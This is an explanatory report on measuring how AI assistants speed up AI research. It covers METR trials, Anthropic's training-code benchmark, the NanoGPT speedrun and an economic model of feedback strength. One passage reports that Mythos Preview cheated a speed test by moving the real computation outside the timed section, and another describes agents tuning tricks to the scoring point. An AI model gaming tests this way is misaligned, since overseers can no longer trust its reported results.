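Staff estimates of the speedup have risen steeply since. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because individual gains don't speed up the company by the same amount. Outsiders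 have little to check the answers against, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Giving the same task to each new model

A fixed test avoids faulty memories and changes in the tasks people choose. With each release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025. The speedup rose to 16.5 times with Opus 4.5, 34 times with Opus 4.6 and 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

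The score rose about 17-fold in eleven months, but multiplying a task speedup by 17 would be a mistake because the test measures how fast the code runs, not how much sooner a researcher finishes a project. Suppose the original code takes 52 hours. The version from Opus 4 takes a little over 17 hours and saves about 35. The version from Mythos Preview takes 1 hour and saves 51, so a score 17 times as high saves only about one and a half times as many hours. Anthropic also notes that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and considers the comparison between models more informative than the absolute numbers.

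Mythos Preview also cheated by moving the real computation to a part of the program that the timer did not cover, which left almost nothing to measure. Anthropic excluded the runs where it detected such problems. By the time of Mythos 5.1, the company had stopped running its automated research tests because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

A speedup estimate can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed, because an assistant can improve with a better scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work). In another of these tests, the task was to speed up a kernel, a small, heavily used piece of code. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster, a smaller speedup than the older Opus 4.5 achieved. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster, slightly more than Mythos Preview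 achieved with the standard one.

In Anthropic's records of everyday use, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. A Claude model judged success, and the mix of work may have shifted. But if the figures are even roughly right, a trial from late 2025 tested an assistant that failed at most of these tasks, whereas the version available six months later usually succeeded.

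None of these tests involves a person working with the assistant. When METR gave up on its follow-up design in February 2026, it listed fixed tasks for people as one alternative, and it published a pilot in November. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants tried to shorten the running time of the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR gave each participant eight hours of active working time and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

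This design suits the purpose well. Nobody has to work without AI, so keen AI users have no reason to avoid the study. The 1.8 is the speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not over working by hand, so it can be used directly to update an older estimate. If a team knew that Opus 4.6 made this kind of work 1.5 times as fast as by hand, it could multiply by 1.8 and expect Fable 5 to make it about 2.7 times as fast as by hand.

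The 1.8 figure comes from one pilot, which METR published as an unpolished research note, and is far too little evidence for a yearly growth rate. The two models came out only about four months apart, so compounding it over a year would give nearly sixfold growth. Making code faster also has a clear score and quick feedback, and METR finds current models especially strong at that kind of task. The measure can also exaggerate small differences. If most participants barely improve their script after the fifth hour, a slightly better assistant will match their final result hours earlier.

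### Correcting an old figure

Suppose that comparable people doing comparable work had a task speedup of $s_1$ in one measurement and $s_2$ in another, $T$ years later. The yearly growth factor is

$$g = \left(\frac{s_2}{s_1}\right)^{1/T}$$

If growth continues at that rate, a speedup $s_0$ that is $a$ years old becomes, for a forecast $h$ years ahead,

$$s = s_0 \times g^{\,a+h}$$

METR's returning developers had a speedup of 1/1.19 (about 0.84, a slowdown) in the first trial and 1/0.82 (about 1.22) in the second, which is growth by a factor of about 1.45. The midpoint of the first trial was April 2025. The second began in August 2025 and METR published it the following February, so its midpoint was probably around November, seven months after the first trial's. Growth by a factor of 1.45 in seven months is equivalent to a factor of about 1.89 a year.

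METR's survey implies slower growth. The reported speedup of 2x is 1.54 times the 1.3x recalled for a year earlier, while the expected 2.5x is only 1.25 times the reported figure.

Suppose a company measured a task speedup of 1.2 six months ago (again an invented figure) and is planning two years ahead. The plan ends two and a half years after the measurement, so at the growth rate from METR's trials, the speedup by then would be 1.2 × 1.89^2.5, or about 5.9. A project that runs for the whole two years depends on the average speedup over that time, which is lower.

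| Growth taken from | Growth per year | Speedup today | Speedup in two years | Average over the two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| METR's survey, forecast for 2026–27 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| METR's survey, 2025–26 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| METR's returning developers | 1.89 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 3.3 |

The updated figure is fairly certain. The three estimates of today's speedup range from 1.3 to 1.7, so 1.2 is too low by any of them. The forecast is much less certain, ranging from 2.1 to 5.9, because the estimates use different growth rates and the differences compound for another two years.

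The trial-based figure is also less certain than it looks in the table. If the errors in the two trials are independent, their confidence intervals imply growth by a factor of about 1.1 to 3.3 a year. The trials also differ in who they cover, since the 19% slowdown is for all sixteen original developers and the 18% saving is for only the ten who came back. The new recruits can't be used for the comparison because they worked on different projects and have no earlier result.

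Anthropic's staff polls would give a far higher growth factor. The speedup staff reported tripled in seven months, from around 4x to around 12x. At that pace, a speedup of 1.2x would pass 130x in two and a half years. Hardly anyone would believe that, which is a good reason not to take growth factors from informal polls.

Amdahl's law is a quick check on more moderate forecasts. Even if the assistant makes some tasks instant, it can reach a speedup of 5.9 only if the remaining tasks took up no more than about 17% of the original working time. A developer who spends a quarter of the week in meetings and on decisions that AI doesn't speed up can't exceed a speedup of 4.

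The formula multiplies the whole speedup, but a forecaster could instead multiply only the gain, meaning the part above 1. In METR's survey the gain went from 0.3 to 1.0, a factor of 3.3. If the company's gain of 0.2 grows at that rate for two and a half years, the speedup reaches about 5.1, compared with the table's 3.5, which is based on the same two survey answers. Growth in the gain can't be calculated from METR's trials because the first gain was negative. Multiplying the whole speedup is the more cautious choice here, but a few months of data can't show which method is right.

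### Practice, task choice and other causes of growth

The growth factor also includes changes in the developers. By the time of the follow-up, METR's returning developers had several more months of experience with AI, and many open-source developers had started using agents. In the 2025 trial, METR saw no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, which suggests that practice does not help quickly. But it could still help over months of daily use, especially if developers must learn to hand over whole tasks and supervise several agents. Suppose that practice alone made the returning developers 10% faster. Better tools would then account for a factor of 1.32 instead of 1.45, or about 1.6 a year instead of 1.89. People probably stop improving once they know a tool well, so a forecaster who extrapolates the full 1.89 would be counting a one-time gain again every year.

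Changes in the choice of tasks can move the factor in either direction. In a trial like METR's, developers withhold more of the tasks where AI helps most as the assistants get better, so the later trial underestimates the speedup by more than the earlier one, and measured growth is too low. In a survey about speed, people increasingly include work they do only because AI has made it quick, so measured growth is too high. Questions about value avoid some of this bias, though people find them harder to answer. Timing a fixed task avoids changes in task choice completely, but it leaves out new work that is worth doing, as a timed trial of Fortran would have.

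The growth factors also don't separate the assistants' contribution to better models from the effect of more computation and staff. This doesn't change the correction for months that have already passed, but a forecaster who keeps the factor constant for future years assumes that the assistants, computation and staff will all keep contributing as before.

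## How much each AI model contributes to the next

No company has published an experiment in which it built the same model twice, once with its AI assistant and once without. That would cost about as much as building an extra model. Companies mostly publish counts of the work that assistants do. These counts are easy to misread, because an assistant can do a lot of work that people could have done nearly as fast, or that made little difference to the model.

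### Code and infrastructure

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only lines of production code that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have said 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at around 80% in April, including code that models and people wrote together.

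The percentage of code that Claude writes doesn't measure its contribution to progress, partly because much of that code adds to what engineers used to write rather than replacing it. A typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024. If Claude writes 80% of that code, its part alone is 6.4 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. At most 1 of that 6.4 replaces code the engineer used to write. The rest is code that people working at the old pace would have written much later or not at all.

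Some of this extra code does little for the next model. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. (An API is the interface through which other programs use a model.) The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Customers presumably benefited, but the fixes didn't take four years off the next model's development.

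A short piece of code can also take more research than a long one. METR (2026) interviewed a contributor to a public contest in training small models, who had spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a fairly small change. A language model estimated the effort at about 7 hours, based on the code and the discussion around it. If an assistant had typed that change, it would have been credited with all of the code despite doing almost none of the work.

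Anthropic's August risk report attributes a "large majority" of merged code to Claude, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026). The risk report puts the speedup of Anthropic's research at less than twofold, though still significant.

An assistant's contribution to the next model is easier to see when it removes a delay. A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. If those jobs were holding up a new model, Claude brought that model forward by about that much. But Anthropic picked this one success, and we can't tell from it how often Claude saves or wastes days of work.

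In February 2026, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and analyse test results. Using a model this way can save time before its own release, without waiting for the next generation, but OpenAI's announcement included no estimate of the time saved.

### Running experiments

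Assistants do best at experiments with a fixed goal and a clear score, such as Anthropic's test of speeding up training code. In April 2026, Anthropic published a less tightly specified example. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of a gap they closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

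The performance gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of this gap in a week. The AI agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The comparison is also uneven, since two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, which is a bigger problem for feedback because a method that works only in a small experiment doesn't improve the next assistant.

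In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Such a system can save a researcher a lot of time, but someone has to keep checking on it, which limits how many tasks one person can run at once.

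Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computation going to internal coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be modest. OpenAI probably wouldn't have made this change if the assistants were useless to its researchers. But the figure measures only computation, and the amount of useful work the assistants do may have grown much less.

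### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement on real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. It chose Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

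The 64% comes from moments Anthropic chose because its researchers had gone wrong, so it does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models had the better idea in only about 20% of those. A model's overall rate would depend on how often researchers go wrong. If they went wrong in one decision out of ten (an invented figure), the model would have the better idea about 24% of the time.

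A researcher could still gain from asking a model that is usually worse if they can tell which of its suggestions are good. Telling is harder for the researcher than it was for the judge, who knew how the session had ended.

Other evidence on AI's research ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution.

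Anthropic argues that assistants with poor judgement could still speed up progress, because ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a model bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. This is plausible, but it assumes researchers can keep finding gains this way for a long time without a major new idea.

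### Data and computing power

Little is public about how much AI contributes to training data. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates even of what companies spend on this data. They also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered web text and better material for the later stages of training. If that is right, counts of code leave out much of what makes a new model better. They mention that AI systems might help improve the data, for example by designing the practice tasks on which models learn through trial and reward, but they have no measurements of this.

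Training computation grows mainly because companies buy more and better chips, but an assistant can also get more out of the chips a company already has. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses Gemini models to write and test programs. Google reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, another case of Amdahl's law.

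AlphaEvolve is unusually clear evidence of feedback because it is a Gemini-based system that reduced Gemini's own training time. The reduction was small, at 1%. That is roughly equivalent to having 1% more computing power, and if training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows by 1% every two and a half days.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that covers all these kinds of work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in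 February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest tier. Claude studied how staff did the tasks and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude instance then assigned the levels.

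One Claude model gathered the evidence about Claude, and another graded it. The second model may catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it could easily share the same blind spots. Work records also probably cover what an agent did more completely than the conversation in which two researchers decided it was worth doing.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make the change in how much work the assistant does look more sudden than it was. For example, if a grader assigns AL4 once the assistant does 80% of a task, and the assistant's share of many tasks rises from 75% to 85%, the index would jump even though the assistant does only slightly more of each task.

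A forecaster also can't convert the index directly into research acceleration. If the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of research time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with other tasks would raise this figure, while supervision and waiting for experiments would lower it. Some of the work also isn't meant to make models more capable. In a sample week in July, about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research went to safety.

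### What agents added to the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a better place to measure results because every entry has a score. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight chips as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, breaking the record 82 times.

People did most of this work. In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records and found four that credited an AI agent, always alongside a person. One of the agents noticed that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. None of the four contributed a deep new idea, but recent records by people alone looked similar in this respect. The biggest idea to come out of the contest was Muon, a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training) that people introduced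 early on. Developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2, later adopted it.

The records partly support Anthropic's point about incremental work. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup to shallow or moderate changes, such as switching to a faster library. But many of these changes took little effort in the contest because contributors got them from published research, and other people had already done the hard part. Ideas that contributors imported directly account for a factor of 6.7.

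METR's July study estimated how much labor this progress takes. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records had taken them about 140 hours and improved the training time by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record, raised those estimates because they were too low, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The hours needed for each 1% hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, though METR doubts that they would stay so steady over a wider range.

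The human effort involved was probably greater than estimated, because the estimate leaves out much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, as well as the research papers they drew on. The estimate also leaves out computing power, but the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on that across all their records.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the 78th record, a program that trained the model in about 86 seconds. The budget covered both the models and the chips for their experiments, and the agents worked alone for up to five days. Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, so each saved roughly a second. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a 4% speedup. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their programs.

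Agents found their cheap improvements early and then made slower progress, so money was not their main limit. They beat people on small budgets and fell behind on large ones. METR calls the budget at which agents and people do equally well the "expenditure horizon". Its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, with the highest for Opus 4.8. That highest estimate depends heavily on the cost of human progress. It would be $120 if each 1% improvement cost people $1,000, or $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

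The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's were good enough to include. Some of the rest came from tricks tuned to the exact point where training reached the target, such as freezing part of the model just before then. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". People had cut the training time by 57% over the previous 15 months or so, and at that pace a 1.5% gain takes about a week.

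These results probably understate what AI contributes to real research. METR tested agents working alone, whereas researchers normally work with them, and a researcher who picks out an agent's good suggestions may do better than either could alone. The starting program also included improvements from earlier agents, which left fewer easy ones to find. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out, METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The improvement from Opus 4.1, which achieved nothing, to Opus 4.8 suggests that the result will soon be out of date.

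### Dividing the gain between algorithms and computation

New models improve because their makers use more training computation and better algorithms. Researchers often multiply training computation by algorithmic efficiency to get effective computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that training computation grows four- to fivefold. If training computation grows 4.5-fold, effective computation grows 3 × 4.5 = 13.5-fold a year.

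Because the two factors multiply, the fair way to divide the growth is to count doublings. A tripling is about 1.6 doublings and a 4.5-fold increase is about 2.2, so algorithms supply 1.6 out of 3.8. With logarithms, the exact share is

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3 + \ln 4.5} \approx 0.42$$

This 42% comes from simple arithmetic on the estimates the economists collected, but they do not give the figure themselves. Only part of it is directly due to the assistant, because people worked on the algorithms too. Suppose the assistant makes algorithmic research $r$ times as fast. Without it, the company would have made only $1/r$ of the algorithmic progress in the same time, so the assistant's share is $1 - 1/r$. That is a third if $r$ is 1.5 and half if $r$ is 2.

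The table applies this to several estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with training computation growing 4.5-fold in each case.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Share of growth from algorithms | Assistants' part if research is 1.5 times as fast | Assistants' part if research is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (early training of the largest models) | 38% | 13% | 19% |
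| 3-fold (early training) | 42% | 14% | 21% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 45% | 15% | 23% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 60% | 20% | 30% |

In August, Anthropic assessed that its research was not yet going twice as fast. By that assessment, the assistants' contribution would be smaller than in the last column. The company may be wrong, and its assessment covers research in general, so it is only a rough guide to work on algorithms.

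The division between algorithms and computation is uncertain, especially for recent models. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training computation since 2024 is scarce. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that extra computation can't explain, so an error in the computation estimate changes both shares. Suppose that effective computation grew 13.5-fold, but training computation grew only threefold. For the same models, algorithms must then have improved 4.5-fold, and their share rises from 42% to 58%.

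The threefold estimate also comes from 2024, before coding agents were widely used. If agents had since doubled the speed of algorithmic research, with nothing else changing, algorithmic efficiency would now grow ninefold a year. Combining the old estimate with today's speedup may therefore understate the assistants' contribution.

Some algorithms also help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale (around 2.5-fold a year) than at small scale (around 1.5-fold). Part of the gain from algorithms therefore depends on the growth in computation, and no formula can attribute that part entirely to either.

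Coding assistants also contribute indirectly to computing power, because companies can spend the revenue from them on chips. This effect depends on sales to customers, and investors still pay for much of the expansion in computing power. A company could get the same chips from the same investors even if its own researchers never used the assistant.

The assistants' contribution can also be measured as the extra time a model would have taken without them. Under the threefold estimate, if assistants make algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast and training computation grows at the same rate with or without them, a model that took a year to build with assistants would have taken about 14 months without them. If they make the research twice as fast, it would have taken about 15 months.

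## Calculating how strong the feedback is

If AI assistants bring a new model forward by two months, the assistant based on that model also arrives two months early and can start helping with the next one sooner. These gains might shrink or grow from one model to the next. To work out which, Cunningham and colleagues adapt a standard economic model of research. The answer depends on one number, the feedback strength, and acceleration is self-sustaining if it is above 1.

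### Jones's equation for research

The economists describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. For bigger changes, a constant elasticity is used as an exponent, so twice as many researchers would make $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4, times as many discoveries.

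In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that links research effort to progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to several kinds of software. With $R$ for research effort, it reads

$$g_A = \theta\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

For AI, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $g_A$ is its growth rate. Research effort combines people's work, AI work and computing power for experiments, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort speeds up research at a given moment. It is probably below 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder the next improvement gets as algorithms get better.

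Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate $g_R$. Algorithmic efficiency then settles at the growth rate where the extra effort just makes up for the extra difficulty, so that $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$. On this steady path, the return to research is

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

With a return of 1, algorithms improve at the same percentage rate as research effort grows. If effort stops growing, progress slows because improvements keep getting harder to find.

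A high return on research effort isn't enough to make progress accelerate. The growth rates behind Moore's law imply a return of four or five, but the chip industry had to keep adding researchers because denser chips did little to increase its research effort. Better AI algorithms can add to research effort by improving the coding assistant.

### Comparing three tools

Take a field whose research effort, apart from any new tool, triples every year, and let $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both be 1. Algorithmic efficiency then triples every year too. (The figures in this comparison are simple arithmetic with the economists' equations, and the paper doesn't give them.)

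Suppose the field gets a machine learning framework that doubles research effort once and then stays the same. The growth rate doubles at first but soon falls back, because researchers reach the harder improvements earlier. Efficiency grows fivefold in the first year, 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third. In the long run, efficiency is twice what it would have been without the framework. When efficiency triples every year, a doubling takes $\ln 2/\ln 3 = 0.63$ years, so the framework leaves the field permanently about 7.6 months ahead.

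The lead is shorter if training computation grows as well. When effective computation grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a doubling from better algorithms gives a lead of only about 3.2 months.

An assistant that keeps improving because its maker buys more chips raises the growth rate for as long as it improves. If it multiplies research effort by an extra 1.5 each year, effort grows 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and algorithmic efficiency eventually settles at the same 4.5-fold rate. When the assistant stops improving, growth gradually returns to threefold a year, but the field remains ahead of where it would have been without the assistant.

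Now let the assistant also improve through its own help with algorithms. Call the growth rate of research effort from outside inputs $h$, which includes the effect of more chips on the assistant. Better algorithms raise the model's capability $C$ with an elasticity of $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, and capability raises research effort with an elasticity of $\varepsilon_{R,C}$. Research effort therefore grows at

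$$g_R = h + \varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\,g_A$$

On a steady path $g_A = r g_R$, so multiplying both sides by $r$ gives

$$g_A = rh + G\,g_A, \qquad G = r\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

and solving for $g_A$ gives

$$g_A = \frac{rh}{1-G}$$

$G$ is the feedback strength. Without feedback, the same assistant would give a growth rate of $rh$, so feedback multiplies the growth rate by $1/(1-G)$. With $G = 0.25$, each percentage point of growth brings another 0.25 points through a better assistant, those bring another 0.06, and so on, up to a total of 1.33. These are logarithmic growth rates, so feedback raises the yearly growth factor to the power of 1.33, and 4.5-fold growth becomes $4.5^{1.33}$, or about 7.4-fold.

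The factor holds only on a steady path and only while $G$ is below 1. If $G$ is 1 or more, each round of improvement causes another at least as big, so the sum has no limit. There is then no steady path, and the growth rate keeps rising.

Even when $G$ is below 1, its full effect takes time to arrive. Suppose a field has been improving steadily at threefold a year, and $G$ jumps from 0 to 0.56, which eventually multiplies the growth rate by 2.3. Growth is 1.6 times as fast as before after one year, 2.0 times after two years and 2.2 times after three. The real delay would be longer, because these equations assume that each better algorithm improves the assistant immediately, whereas a company first has to train a new model.

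Feedback below 1 also makes growth slow less quickly if staff and computing power stop growing. Starting from a threefold yearly pace, growth would slow to about 1.4-fold within two years without feedback, but only to about 1.8-fold with $G$ at 0.56, and it would still be slowing in both cases. With $G$ above 1, growth would speed up, which is what the economists mean by self-sustaining acceleration.

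### The threshold of 15% per ECI point

The economists had rough estimates for two of the three numbers in $G$, so they calculated how large the third would have to be. With a return to research of 1 and an elasticity of capability to algorithms of 6.5, $G$ reaches 1 when

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

To reach the threshold, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) must therefore add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

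The return of 1 comes from dividing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, according to a 2024 estimate, and the economists take research effort to triple as well. They measure the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. They use spending because a company would move money from salaries to chips if a dollar spent on chips brought more progress, so spending shares should roughly match elasticities. The weights make little difference here because staff and computing power have both grown about threefold a year.

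But the staff figures include employees who do no research, and the chip figures include chips that serve customers. The calculation also leaves out growth in the computing power used to run researchers' AI assistants, which was probably small until coding agents arrived. The result depends even more on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one of the previous section's estimates, and research effort still triples, the return is $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per ECI point.

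The economists define capability as $e^{\text{ECI}}$, so one more ECI point multiplies capability by about 2.7. The elasticity of 6.5 therefore means that a model gains about 4.5 ECI points when its training computation doubles. This unusual scale doesn't affect $G$, because a different one would raise $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ and lower $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ by the same factor, or the reverse.

The economists consider this the best-measured link, but it relies on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability just as more computation does. This assumption fails if some algorithms help only in large models. The ECI also covers many abilities that have little to do with AI research. If a new model improves mainly at coding and running experiments, it could add more to research effort than its ECI score suggests.

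### Why 9% is below the threshold, and how sure that is

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the remaining link, from capability to research effort, so they make a rough comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain for programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. If productivity rose from 1x to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in its poll, it grew by a factor of $4^{1/16}$ per point, or about 9%. This is below the 15% threshold, so the feedback would not yet sustain acceleration by itself. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to grow nearly 12-fold over the 16 points.

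The 9% is probably too high as an average, since the 4x is likely an overestimate and measures people's productivity, not total research effort. The comparison also mixes two models, because staff reported the 4x for Claude Mythos Preview but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the same gain is spread over more points, and the average gain per point is lower.

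An average can also hide a recent rise in $G$. Suppose productivity went from 1x to 1.5x over the first ten points and from 1.5x to 4x over the last six (an invented split). $G$ would be about 0.26 in the earlier period and 1.06 in the later one, while the average would still be 0.56. The economists expect this elasticity to be rising, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research productivity than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

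The paper also offers another way to estimate the link, from what companies spend. It treats AI labour as $C^{\gamma}K$, where $K$ is the computing power that runs the assistants and $\gamma$ says how much capability is worth compared with more copies. Estimates of $\gamma$ lie between 0.15 and 0.3, so one more ECI point is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more copies of the assistant. The elasticity of research effort to capability is then

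$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \gamma\,S_K$$

where $S_K$ is the share of research spending that goes on running assistants. No company publishes this share. If it were 10%, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ would be 0.015 to 0.03, far below the threshold, and $G$ would be 0.1 to 0.2. To reach the threshold, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running assistants.

This is a useful check on the staff poll, because a company that really got a fourfold gain from its assistants would have good reason to spend heavily on them. But the estimates of $\gamma$ combine separate studies of older models on different tasks. Spending is also a good measure of the assistants' value only if companies already spend the right amount, which is unlikely when OpenAI's share grew 100-fold in six months.

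### How much the feedback adds to a forecast

A forecaster can turn these estimates into a correction, though the paper doesn't. The table keeps the economists' return of 1 and elasticity of 6.5, and spreads different productivity gains over the same 16 ECI points. The gains of 1.4x and 2x are the lowest and highest medians in METR's survey of technical workers. The table also assumes that algorithmic efficiency would triple each year without feedback, and that training computation grows 4.5-fold a year with or without it.

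| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Feedback strength $G$ | Factor $1/(1-G)$ | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Speed of ECI growth compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.14 | 1.2 | 3.6-fold | 1.07 |
| 2x | 0.28 | 1.4 | 4.6-fold | 1.17 |
| 4x | 0.56 | 2.3 | 12-fold | 1.54 |
| 4x, with human labour a third of research effort | 0.19 | 1.2 | 3.9-fold | 1.10 |

The last row assumes that people supply one third of research effort and computing power supplies the rest. A fourfold gain in people's productivity then multiplies research effort by only $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6. The one-third comes from an estimate, cited by the economists, of the share of model training costs that went on researchers' salaries. If this share is right, even Anthropic's high figure gives a modest correction. The human share affects the answer about as much as the disagreement over whether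 assistants make people 1.4 or four times as productive.

Whether the share stays at a third depends on how well extra labour can make up for a lack of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With their main model, they found that labour and computing power can replace each other, but a version that allowed for the growing size of the best AI models gave a conflicting result.

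The correction to capability growth is smaller than the factor in the table, because feedback speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth in training computation. In the 4x case, algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast, but ECI scores rise only 1.5 times as fast.

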